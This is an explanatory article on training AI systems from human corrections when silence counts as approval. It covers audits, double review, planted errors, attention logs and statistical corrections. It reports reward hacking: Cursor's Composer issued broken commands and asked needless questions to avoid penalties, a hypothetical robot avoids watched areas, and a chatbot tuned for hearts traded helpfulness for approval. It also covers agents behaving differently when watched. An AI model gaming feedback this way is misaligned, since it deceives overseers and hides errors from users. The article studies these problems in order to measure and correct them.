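Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that makes larger changes to code, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Composer's edits became 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both measures count a user's silence as success. They can show real improvement, but an edit with a hidden bug also stays in the code and draws no complaint until somebody finds the bug.

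### Why users stay silent

The request for a curry recipe fits several explanations, and so would no further message at all.

| Reason for silence | Example | What it implies about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The user knows about food safety and agrees | It was probably good |
| Gave up | The user has already rephrased the question twice | It was probably bad |
| Did not notice the error | The user skimmed past "two weeks" | Very little |
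| Could not judge | The user has no idea how long rice keeps | It sounded plausible |
| Left | The phone rang | Nothing |

Users can easily object to an answer in the wrong language or to code that crashes immediately. They are much less likely to object to a false date, an invented reference or a security flaw in a program that otherwise works. These errors are hard to check for, and fluent writing gives users no reason to look for them.

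Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain obvious errors and 50 contain errors that users can't easily check. Users object to 60% of the obvious errors, 2% of the hidden ones and none of the good answers. If the developer keeps only the answers that drew no objection, 20 obvious errors and 49 hidden ones remain. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 7.1%, but the share of answers with hidden errors stays at about 5%. Hidden errors now make up 71% of all errors, up from half.

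Training on objections could also discourage a chatbot from admitting uncertainty. In the table, each answer gets a reward of +1 if the user moves on and −1 if they object. The probabilities are made up.

| Answer to a hard question | Chance of an objection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 1% | 0.98 |
| Wrong but convincing | 2% | 0.96 |
| "I'm not sure" | 30% | 0.40 |

With these numbers, training barely favors true answers over convincing false ones, and it strongly discourages the chatbot from saying that it isn't sure. The 30% may be too high. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of chatbot answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. If users don't mind admissions of uncertainty, the only problem is that training hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

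### Does training reward the errors that users can't see?

The most direct evidence comes from Meta's experiment with hearts, in which Han and colleagues used a reward model that predicts whether a message will get a heart. They found that the model seemed poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Among messages with hearts, they found many with an encouraging tone and some factual answers that users apparently *perceived* as correct. The model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

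They then trained chatbots to earn more hearts while also being helpful and safe. The version that put the most weight on hearts got 28% more from real users, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. These results show that users' approval can be a poor guide to whether an answer is true, and that training can exploit the difference between approval and quality, though they don't measure how many more false answers the chatbot gave. Hearts are a deliberate sign of approval, so a system that counts silence as approval might behave differently.

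Composer's training shows what an agent can learn from missing feedback. Its developers originally discarded examples in which it issued an invalid command. Because these examples never earned a negative reward, it learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Like the delivery robot that moves to the unwatched estate, it avoided penalties without doing the work better.

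In the Composer post, Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder for a model to get away with among real users than on a benchmark, and that each attempt becomes a bug report. This is plausible for failures that somebody notices. Cursor caught Composer's excessive questions because it was monitoring how often the model edited code. A subtle bug in code that users accept and keep would produce no such report.

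Having another language model check the answers may not catch these errors. In their 2026 experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a strong model judge 205 pairs of revised answers. In each pair, the large model had fixed the planted error with feedback and failed to fix it without. The judge preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. In real conversations the figure was 34%, but it is less reliable because human annotators often disagreed with the automatic check of which answers had fixed the problem.

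## How can the bias be measured?

A developer who trains a robot on its supervisor's silences needs to know how much of the uncorrected behaviour was unacceptable and how much those missed errors changed what the robot learned. The first figure doesn't determine the second, because a few missed errors can change the learned objective a lot if they all reinforce the same bad habit, while many scattered ones may barely change it.

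### Random audits

The simplest check is to review a random sample of the actions that nobody corrected. Suppose the depot's log holds 10,000 uncorrected actions. An auditor watches recordings of 500 and judges 15 unacceptable. That is 3%, so the software probably counted about 300 errors as good behaviour. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.8% to 4.9%, or 180 to 490 errors.

If the supervisor rightly corrected another 100 actions, the robot made about 400 errors in all and the detection rate was 25%. The interval for the missed errors gives a detection rate between about 17% and 36%. If the rate is 25% and the supervisor never corrects a right action, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75, or about 1.3.

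Lawyers use the same check on documents that their search software has set aside unread, and call the share of those documents that are relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, and the field became oddly fixated on that number. The margin for a sample of that size is two points when about half the documents are relevant, but about 0.7 points when 3% are.

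Audits work less well when errors are very rare. If the supervisor missed only nine errors in 10,000 actions, a sample of 500 would contain none of them 63% of the time. An auditor who finds no errors in 500 actions can rule out an error rate above about 0.6%, but the 10,000 actions could still contain about 60 missed errors.

The sample also has to be random within each kind of place. In the high street and estate example, about 1% of uncorrected actions were unacceptable on the high street and 28% on the estate. Auditing both together would give about 15%, which is too high for the high street and too low for the estate.

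Auditors make mistakes too. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) studies this problem for factory-style inspections. If the depot's auditor recognises only 80% of errors, the 15 they found imply about 19 in the sample and 375 in the log. If they also wrongly flag 1% of acceptable actions, about five of the 15 were false alarms, and the estimate for the log falls to about 250.

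### Double review

A second reviewer can help to estimate what the first one missed. Suppose two people independently review the same recordings. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40, or 30%. If they found 30% of all errors, their 30 errors imply a total of 100:

Total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the reviewers found 58 different errors, so 42 remain unseen.

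Biologists know this method as capture-recapture. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 estimate of how many fish migrated into a Danish fjord. They calculated the underlying probabilities exactly and found that the standard estimates are often too small. If every possible total is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an average of 113 errors in the depot example, with a standard deviation of 26 because the estimate is based on only twelve shared errors.

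A more serious problem is that some errors are hard for everyone. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) explains that the estimated total is too low when the same individuals are easy to catch both times. For reviewers, the size of this effect depends on how strongly their misses correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that gives the share of errors both reviewers miss:

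Both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The depot's reviewers miss 60% and 70% of 100 errors. If ρ is 0, they both miss the same 42. If ρ is 0.3, they both miss about 49, and the number they both catch rises from 12 to about 19. The capture-recapture estimate then falls to 63 errors in total, with only 12 unseen, although about 49 were actually missed by both.

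A correlation of 0.3 is realistic if the reviewers are language models. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same claims and found average correlations between 0.25 and 0.42, depending on how they read the models' judgements. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. Using more capable models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that such models make more similar mistakes.

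### Planted errors

A developer can also plant errors and count how many the supervisor catches. At many airports, software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer reports them. The depot could splice a recorded garden crossing into the live camera feed. Anthropic's test with a dangerous permission prompt worked the same way. The share of planted errors that people catch directly estimates the detection rate, provided they respond to planted and real errors alike.

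Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues checked this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using four years of records from a European airport. They compared about 1.2 million planted images with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past security. Officers who caught more of the planted threats also caught more of the real items. But officers caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images, so the planted images were a better guide to which officers were good at the job than to how many real threats got through.

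Telling good officers from bad ones took a lot of data. Early in the study, about 100 planted images per officer were enough for a rough comparison. By the end, most officers were catching nearly all of them, and a comparison precise enough to base serious decisions on would have needed 728 images per officer in six months, more than any officer saw.

Planted errors can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 planted images. The officers judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If officers learn to spot the fakes, their scores overstate how well they detect real threats.

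Planting errors also changes how vigilant people are. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulated surveillance task in which participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. Planting extra Ts helped them find the real Ts but not the Os, and vice versa.

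A detection rate measured with planted errors therefore applies only while the planting continues, and only to similar errors. If the depot plants garden crossings for a month, it can't use the result to judge last year's silences or to estimate how often the supervisor misses a robot crowding a pedestrian. It also has to keep the planted clips out of the training data, or each one the supervisor misses will be counted as another approved garden crossing.

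### Gaze and activity logs

The depot could instead record signs of attention, such as which camera feed was open, where the supervisor was looking and when they last touched the controls. These records are most useful for identifying silences to ignore, since a supervisor's silence carries no information if the feed was closed. Even with the feed open, the supervisor may have missed the error.

Combining such a record with an audit helps separate the watching probability w from the correction probability d. Suppose the feed was open during 30% of the robot's errors and the audit puts the detection rate at 25%. The supervisor then corrected about 83% of the errors that appeared on an open feed. The other 17% includes errors that the supervisor misjudged or missed while looking elsewhere.

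Eye tracking can narrow this down but doesn't show whether people understood what they saw. In one of the experiments by Becker and colleagues, participants missed 32% of the rare letters when there were no planted ones. They never looked at about 18% of the rare letters, and they looked directly at another 14% without recognising them, so that 14% would appear in a gaze log as watched.

For more complicated work, signs of attention are even harder to interpret. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. The participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such defects. The researchers recorded their eye movements, heart rate, typing and cursor movements:

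- Gaze was not a reliable sign of success. People who fixed the defect shifted their gaze less often on average, but this pattern did not hold up when the researchers compared the same person's successes and failures.
- Heart rate and breathing did not differ between successes and failures.
- People who fixed the defect spent *more* of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An activity log that treated inactivity as inattention would have got this backwards.

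Time spent on the task was a better indicator. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though they probably spent some of the extra time making the repair.

Many participants checked, but not in a way that would expose the defect. They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases but produced evidence of the defect in only 35, and in five of those 35 they misread it. Asking people how sure they were wouldn't have helped much, since they rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. Similarly, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface for reviewing an agent's work made people faster and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

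### From missed errors to a changed objective

A developer can measure the bias in simulation, since nobody can replay the depot's history with a perfect supervisor. The developer writes a program with access to the true reward to act as the supervisor, watching with probability w and correcting with probability d. They train the robot several times with both probabilities set to 1, then several times with lower values, keeping everything else the same. If the two groups of robots differ by more than the usual variation between training runs, the missed corrections are the cause.

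A simple case shows why this step is necessary. Suppose the robot gains 1 point for the time saved by an unacceptable garden crossing and loses 5 points if it is corrected. Its average reward is then 1 − 5wd for crossing and 0 for keeping to the pavement.

| Detection rate (wd) | Average reward for crossing | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −3.5 | Keep to the pavement |
| 36% | −0.8 | Keep to the pavement |
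| 25% | −0.25 | Keep to the pavement |
| 17% | +0.15 | Cross the garden |

The robot's behaviour changes completely when the detection rate falls below 20%, but is the same at 25% as at 90%. The random audit estimated the detection rate at 25%, with an interval from 17% to 36%. This interval includes rates below 20%, so the audit can't show whether this robot would learn to cross gardens, though a larger one could.

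Researchers already use simulated supervisors with deliberate flaws. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021) compare two pieces of behaviour but sometimes give the wrong answer, put too much weight on recent events, or skip the question when neither option is good enough. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) simulated supervisors who intervened late. Robots with late supervisors learned less well overall than those with prompt ones, though the delay might have made them more robust by adding variety to their training.

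A developer can compare the results by counting how often each robot crosses gardens, or by scoring both robots with the true reward. Comparing the learned reward functions directly is harder, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which policy is best. *STARC* (2023) proposes a family of distance measures that first remove such differences. It also shows that an earlier measure, EPIC, can give a nonzero distance between two reward functions that rank all policies identically. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that STARC distances are preferable because a small distance guarantees that optimising one reward function instead of the other can't lose much reward, while a large distance means that it could.

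*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the supervisor can cause a large error in the learned reward. This is a worst-case result for learning from demonstrations, and in the paper's experiments the learned reward improved steadily as the model became more accurate. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that halving the error in w will halve the error in the objective.

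### Do simulated supervisors behave like people?

The reliability of these comparisons depends on how closely the simulated supervisor matches real people. Teegavarapu and colleagues designed one to react to stalled progress, and six learning algorithms ranked in the same order with it as with real people. The order was different with a simulated supervisor that intervened at random but as often as real people. Matching the overall rate of interventions is therefore not enough, and matching the detection rate may not be enough either.

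Only four people took part, and two of the six algorithms were versions of the same method. A matching order also doesn't mean that the success rates matched. The study is further limited as a measure of the effect of silence, because the researchers tested when people intervene but didn't separately measure how often they were watching. A closer test would compare robots trained by real supervisors who were away from the screen for known periods with robots trained by simulated supervisors who had the same absences.

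### Bounds when the watching probability is unknown

Sometimes a developer has only an old log, with no recordings to audit. They can still work out how bad things could be. If the supervisor correctly stopped C errors, the expected number of missed errors is:

Missed = C × (1 − wd) / (wd)

The table uses the 100 corrections and 10,000 uncorrected actions from the audit example, with d at 0.9.

| Lowest plausible w | Most errors missed | Share of uncorrected actions |
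|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 122 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 270 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,011 | 10% |
| No lower limit | 10,000 | 100% |

The lower limit on w has to hold for the moments when the robot made errors, because a supervisor who watches half of all actions might see only a tenth of the unacceptable ones. The developer can then train simulated robots across the whole range of plausible values and plan for the worst result. In the garden example, with d at 0.9, the robot learns to cross if w is below about 0.22, so the limit must be above that value to rule out crossing.

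Bounds are also possible when nobody knows how accurate the reviewers are. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing the right answer. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten of 100 such pairs, and both also accept the true claim in six of those ten. The check then proves that they share at least six errors.

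In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so they look the same as two correct judgements. In the researchers' tests on written answers, the check exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

### Faults the auditor can't recognise

People can make the same kind of consistent mistake. Suppose a strip of grass looks like a public verge but belongs to a resident. The supervisor lets the robot cross it, and the auditor and a second reviewer, watching the same footage, agree. If the log contained another 100 errors like this one, the two reviewers would still find 40 and 30 errors with 12 in common, and still estimate a total of 100. The depot would not plant such a crossing as a test either, because nobody there knows it is an error.

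A larger sample doesn't help, since every extra clip goes to someone with the same blind spot. The depot needs information that its footage doesn't contain, such as a map of property boundaries or a complaint from the resident.

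## How can training correct for corrections that never came?

If the depot's audit is right and the supervisor corrected only 25% of the robot's errors, the other 75% went into the training data as good driving. The audit identifies only the few missed errors in its sample, so the developer can't relabel the others. Training can still allow for the missing corrections on average if the developer knows or assumes something about when the supervisor was watching.

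### Treating silence as unlabelled

The simplest change is to leave uncorrected actions unlabelled instead of counting silence as approval. The log then holds some actions that the supervisor marked as unacceptable and many more that could be acceptable or unacceptable. Researchers call learning from this kind of data positive-unlabelled learning. "Positive" refers to the class that the labels mark, so at the depot the positives are the unacceptable actions.

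Elkan and Noto (2008) faced this problem in biology in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Their database listed over 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes, but nobody keeps a list of proteins that are not involved. Some unlisted proteins belonged in the database, and Elkan and Noto wanted to find them.

Let g be the share of actions of a given kind that the supervisor corrects, and c the detection rate. If the supervisor catches the same share of errors everywhere and never corrects an acceptable action, then:

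Share of actions that are unacceptable = g / c

Suppose the supervisor corrects 10% of the robot's turns into a certain driveway. With a detection rate of 25%, about 40% of those turns are unacceptable. Out of 100 turns, 40 are unacceptable, 10 of them draw a correction and 30 pass in silence. Each of the 90 uncorrected turns therefore has a one-in-three chance of being unacceptable. The general formula is:

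Chance that an uncorrected action is unacceptable = ((1 − c) / c) × (g / (1 − g))

Elkan and Noto use this chance as a training weight. The software includes each uncorrected turn twice, once as unacceptable with a weight of 1/3 and once as acceptable with a weight of 2/3. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) would count the same turn as good enough with full weight.

The developer can estimate the detection rate c from the log if some kind of action is always unacceptable, such as driving through a flowerbed. The correction rate for that action then equals c. In a simulated example, Elkan and Noto labelled a random 20% of the positives and estimated that rate as 19.3% from only 20 labelled examples. On real protein records, their methods did better than the best earlier method.

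The calculation at the depot can go wrong because many positive-unlabelled algorithms are designed for unlabelled examples that represent all behaviour, while those in an intervention log exclude the corrected actions. In the driveway example, a third of the remaining turns are unacceptable, compared with 40% of all turns. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that this mismatch biases the results, and fixes it by adding the labelled examples back into the unlabelled set during training.

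False alarms also affect the estimate. If the supervisor corrects 1% of acceptable actions, the estimate for the driveway falls slightly, from 40% to 37.5%. But for a street with a 1% correction rate, simple division gives an estimate of 4% unacceptable actions when the true figure could be zero. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* deals with a related problem, correcting measures of a classifier's accuracy when some labelled positives are wrong.

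Dividing every correction rate by the same number doesn't change which situations look worst, but it matters when the robot weighs corrections against something else. In the earlier example, the robot gained 1 point for an unacceptable garden crossing and lost 5 if the supervisor corrected it, so it learned to cross once the detection rate fell below 20%. The developer can fix this by dividing the penalty by the detection rate. At a 17% detection rate, each correction would subtract about 29 points, so the average penalty would return to 5 and crossing would be worth −4.

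### An unlabelled step can still gain value

In reinforcement learning, a step without a label takes on value from the steps that follow it. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, trained agents to drive in several simulators and in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, using a supervisor's interventions and no other reward. Their method assigns +1 to what the supervisor does after taking over and −1 to the action the supervisor overruled. It assigns no value directly to an uncorrected step, which instead receives most of the value of the best action available at the next step.

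Suppose 99% of the value passes back at each step. The delivery robot can reach a street where the supervisor once demonstrated good driving in 20 steps through a garden or 60 steps along the pavement. The garden route gets a value of about 0.82 and the pavement route about 0.55. Nobody labelled the garden route as good, but the robot will still prefer it unless a correction lowers its value. Peng and colleagues see no problem here, because they assume uncorrected steps match what the person wants.

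They also tried a more obvious scheme, which rewarded every step under human control with +1. The agent didn't learn the task, because it could earn the reward by misbehaving until the human took over.

### Weighting corrections by how likely they were

A single detection rate isn't enough when attention varies from place to place. In the flowerbed example, the supervisor catches 81% of errors on the high street and 9% on the estate. A developer who measured the rate on the high street and applied it everywhere would estimate that 5% of actions are unacceptable on the high street and 3.3% on the estate. The estate would still look safer, although its true figure is 30%.

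Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each label by the probability that it would appear, called its propensity. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applied the idea to search engines. A person who doesn't click on the tenth result may have found it irrelevant or may never have looked that far. In the basic model, people click on a result if they look at it and find it relevant. If they look at the tenth result only 10% of the time, each click on it counts as ten. The method needs no label for results that nobody clicked.

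Joachims and colleagues sometimes swapped the top result with a random lower one to find out how often people look at each position. If the same result gets clicks from 30% of users at the top and 6% in fifth place, people look at fifth place one-fifth as often as the top. The depot could similarly change which robot appears in the largest window on the supervisor's screen.

The researchers tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, after a week of swaps. They mixed the results of two ranking systems, one trained with the weights and one without, and recorded which system's results got more clicks in each search. The weighted system won 95 searches and lost 60, with 102 ties. In simulations, the unweighted system barely improved with more data, because extra clicks repeated the same bias. The weighted system kept improving until it nearly matched one trained on complete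 expert ratings.

For the two regions, the developer divides each correction rate by the watching probability:

- High street: 4.05% / 0.9 = 4.5%
- Estate: 2.7% / 0.1 = 27%

This restores the right order, so a robot that minimises the weighted corrections no longer gains by moving to the estate. Both figures are still a tenth too low, because even a watching supervisor misses one error in ten. Dividing by the full detection rates, 81% and 9%, gives the true values of 5% and 30%.

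To train a classifier, the developer also has to adjust the number of acceptable examples. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) does this with negative weights. On the estate, each correction counts as 11.1 unacceptable actions and cancels 10.1 of the uncorrected ones. Out of 1,000 actions, the 27 corrections count as 300 unacceptable actions, and the 973 uncorrected ones shrink to 700. The method still doesn't identify which 273 of the uncorrected actions were errors, but the totals used in training are right on average.

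### The price of large weights

When the supervisor rarely watches, the estimate depends on a handful of corrections with very large weights. The table shows this effect for 1,000 actions on the estate, if each action has an independent chance of being watched. The last column gives the average estimate and its standard deviation.

| Actions watched | Expected corrections | Weight of each correction | Estimated share unacceptable |
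|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 270 | 1.1 | 30% ± 1.6 points |
| 10% | 27 | 11 | 30% ± 5.7 points |
| 1% | 2.7 | 111 | 30% ± 18 points |
| 0% | 0 | undefined | no estimate |

In the third row, there is a 7% chance that the log contains no corrections, in which case the method reports a perfect record. The spread would be even wider if the supervisor watched a few whole sessions instead of scattered moments.

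Joachims and colleagues had the same difficulty, and with little data their weighted system did worse than the unweighted one. They reduced the problem by clipping, which raises every propensity below a chosen minimum to that minimum. With a minimum of 5%, each correction in the third row would count as 20 actions instead of 111, and the standard deviation would fall to about 3 points. But the average estimate would also fall, from 30% to 5.4%. Clipping is a reasonable way to steady a search ranking, but on a street the supervisor rarely watches, it brings back much of the bias the weights were supposed to remove.

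Mistakes in the propensities have a similar effect. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities did little harm, whereas underestimating them could make the ranking worse. *PUe* (2026), a method for training classifiers on biased positive-unlabelled data, gives the same warning about underestimates. Suppose the estate's true detection rate is 9%. A developer who assumes 4.5% will conclude that 60% of the robot's actions there are unacceptable, and one who assumes 18% will conclude that 15% are. The first mistake is larger, but it only makes the robot too cautious, while the second leaves half of the bad driving uncounted. Overestimating the detection rate is statistically safer, but it may be more dangerous when the robot can damage things.

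Weighting corrections can't help in a region the supervisor never watches. The log will contain no corrections from that region, whether the robot behaves perfectly there or drives through the flowerbeds.

### Acceptable or unseen?

All of these weights rely on a detection rate, which the log doesn't record. The log gives only the correction rate, which is a product of two unknowns:

Correction rate = detection rate × share of actions that are unacceptable

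*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives this equation for positive-unlabelled data in general. A correction rate of 2.7% on the estate fits any of these explanations, and many others between them:

| Detection rate | Share unacceptable |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 9% | 30% |
| 2.7% | 100% |

This is an identification problem, meaning that no amount of the same data can settle the question. Another million actions would measure the 2.7% more precisely but wouldn't show which row is correct. Doctors' records can have the same ambiguity. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but may record only the positive results. A patient with no diagnosis on file may be healthy or may never have been tested.

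If any example could have any propensity, the two explanations would be impossible to separate, so Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity depends on fewer features than the label does. For example, the supervisor's attention might depend only on the street, while whether an action is acceptable also depends on the surface the robot drives on. The detection rate is then constant within each street, and the developer can estimate it as Elkan and Noto do, from an action that is always unacceptable. If the supervisor corrects 9% of flowerbed crossings on the estate, dividing 2.7% by 9% gives the correct 30%.

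The estimate goes wrong if the supervisor is more likely to notice what happens in a flowerbed than on a lawn. If they correct 18% of flowerbed crossings but still only 9% of other errors, the developer will conclude that just 15% of actions on the estate are unacceptable.

Bekker and colleagues tested their method, which estimates the propensities and the classifier together, on eight public datasets. They hid labels with probabilities that depended on features they had added. The method did significantly better than two methods that assume a constant propensity, and it also beat the naive approach of treating every unlabelled example as a negative. On some datasets, the naive approach beat the constant-propensity methods, so a correction based on the wrong assumption can be worse than none. The tests favoured the new method because the researchers specified which features determined the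 propensity, whereas a developer would have to guess what attracts a supervisor's attention.

The same problem affects language models trained on users' reactions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider users who copy a chatbot's answer. A user copies an answer only if they like it and are in the habit of copying that kind of answer. People often copy good factual answers but rarely copy good conversation. Suppose users like 80% of both kinds of answer, and copy 60% of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the conversational ones they like. They then like about 62% of the factual answers they don't copy and about 79% of the conversational answers they don't copy.

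ImplicitRM, a method from Wang and colleagues, trains one network to predict whether the user likes an answer and another to predict whether they would copy it if they liked it. Each uncopied answer counts partly as liked and partly as disliked, according to the two predictions. They prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the probabilities are right. But both networks take the same prompt and answer as input, and the method multiplies their predictions to get the probability of copying. Swapping the predictions would fit the copying data equally well, so something else has to determine which network represents liking.

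*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* avoids estimating propensities by making a different assumption about which positives get labeled. I-SABL could infer what a trainer's silence meant partly because the trainer also gave explicit rewards and punishments. The depot supervisor has only a stop button, so the developer needs either a defensible assumption or another source of evidence.

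### Audits and watching times

A small audit can rule out most rows of the table. Suppose an auditor reviews a random 100 of the estate's uncorrected actions and finds 28 unacceptable. Of every 1,000 actions, 973 go uncorrected, so about 272 of those would be missed errors. Adding the 27 corrected errors gives 299, an overall error rate of about 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 39%, which excludes the other three rows. The estimate requires no assumption about the supervisor's attention, only an auditor who recognises errors.

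A record of when the supervisor was watching lets the developer calculate the correction rate for watched actions alone. On the estate, the supervisor watched 100 of the 1,000 actions and corrected 27 of those. If there were no false alarms, at least 27% of the watched actions were unacceptable. To get from 27% to the true 30%, the developer also has to know that a watching supervisor catches 90% of errors. If the supervisor caught only half, the same record would imply 54%. The estimate applies to all 1,000 actions only if the watched ones were typical.

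Knowing when the supervisor was watching also improves the labels. Of the 73 actions that the supervisor watched and let pass, 3 were unacceptable, or about 4%, compared with 28% for all silences on the estate. A developer who counts only the watched silences as approval therefore removes most of the false approvals without estimating any propensities, but has to discard 900 of the 1,000 actions.

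### Robots that know when someone is watching

A robot that knows when its teacher is watching can also change how it behaves. In 2018, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, proposed that a robot should experiment while its teacher is watching and stick to approved actions otherwise. When the teacher is watching, half of their algorithm's choices are actions the teacher hasn't seen, and half are actions that have received more praise than criticism. When nobody is watching, it chooses only from the second group, as long as there are any such actions for the current situation.

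The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to push a cup to the edge of a table without knocking it off. A simulated teacher gave feedback 90% of the time when attentive and never when inattentive. They compared the total reward over 100 attempts with that of an ordinary version that ignored attention:

| When the teacher was attentive | Improvement in total reward |
|---|---|
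| Two sessions of ten attempts | 44% |
| Half of the attempts | 26% |
| All of the attempts | 6% |

The benefit was largest when attention was scarce. A test with a real robot was less conclusive. Ten people taught the robot for ten attempts, left it alone for five, and then returned for four more. The new algorithm earned slightly more reward on average, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Its advantage was larger when the researchers continued the training in simulation, but still not statistically significant.

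Kessler Faulkner and colleagues told the robot when the teacher was attentive, so the study doesn't show how well the approach works when a robot has to judge attention from a camera. The teachers also had a "Good" button, which the depot supervisor doesn't have, so the delivery robot would have to build its list of approved actions from the times the supervisor watched and said nothing. It would then try unfamiliar routes in front of the supervisor and keep to familiar ones at other times, which is the opposite of moving to the estate to avoid corrections.

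This is only as safe as the record of when the supervisor was paying attention. If the log records an open camera feed as attention while the supervisor is on the phone, crossing a garden can end up on the approved list, and the robot can then do it unsupervised.

### Modelling the supervisor's decision

MILE, the method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, predicts whether a person will intervene from the effort of intervening and from how much better the person's own action would be than the one they expect from the robot. The person's preferred actions and expectations are unknown, so MILE trains a neural network to predict each. The network for preferred actions becomes the robot's policy, and the network for expectations, called the mental model, is discarded after training.

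The method doesn't need a reward function. It assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities. If the supervisor would keep to the pavement 90% of the time and cross the garden 10% of the time, keeping to the pavement is better by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With the effort of intervening set to 1, the model predicts that the supervisor will intervene 81% of the time if they expect the robot to cross the garden, and 14% of the time if they expect it to keep to the pavement.

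Training adjusts both networks to make predicted interventions match real ones. It also teaches the policy to imitate what the supervisor did after taking over, and gives the two goals equal weight. If the supervisor doesn't intervene in a garden crossing, MILE can account for this by lowering its estimate of how much the supervisor minds crossings, or by inferring that they didn't expect this one.

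Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE in simulation on Lunar Lander and three robot-arm tasks. In a longer test on two of the arm tasks, where the robot made one attempt between updates, it matched the simulated expert's success rate within ten rounds and then surpassed it. Most competing methods fell short, but they became competitive when the researchers also gave them the complete expert demonstrations they normally have. MILE's advantage is therefore clearest when no demonstrations are available.

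The researchers then used a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. The arm started with a policy that couldn't complete the task. After four rounds of three attempts each, with a person intervening, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the other methods had improved little.

In a user study on the same task, ten people intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, and MILE predicted their interventions better than either a standard neural network or a rule that always predicted no intervention. This is evidence that the model captures something about real people, which the simulations could not show. But the participants had just watched three of the robot's attempts and were supervising a short session in person. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, and that the model ignores what happened before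 the current moment.

The model also has no term for inattention. Suppose the supervisor who would correct 81% of expected crossings watches only 30% of the time, and so corrects 24%. To match that rate, MILE would have to estimate that the supervisor keeps to the pavement only a little over 60% of the time. The silences would then train the robot to cross, although imitating the supervisor's corrections would push the policy back towards the pavement.

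Multiplying the predicted probability of a correction by w, the probability that the supervisor is watching, would fix the model. It would also bring back the identification problem, because a distracted supervisor who strongly dislikes crossings and an attentive one who hardly minds them can produce the same correction rate. So the developer would still need to get w from an audit or a record of attention.

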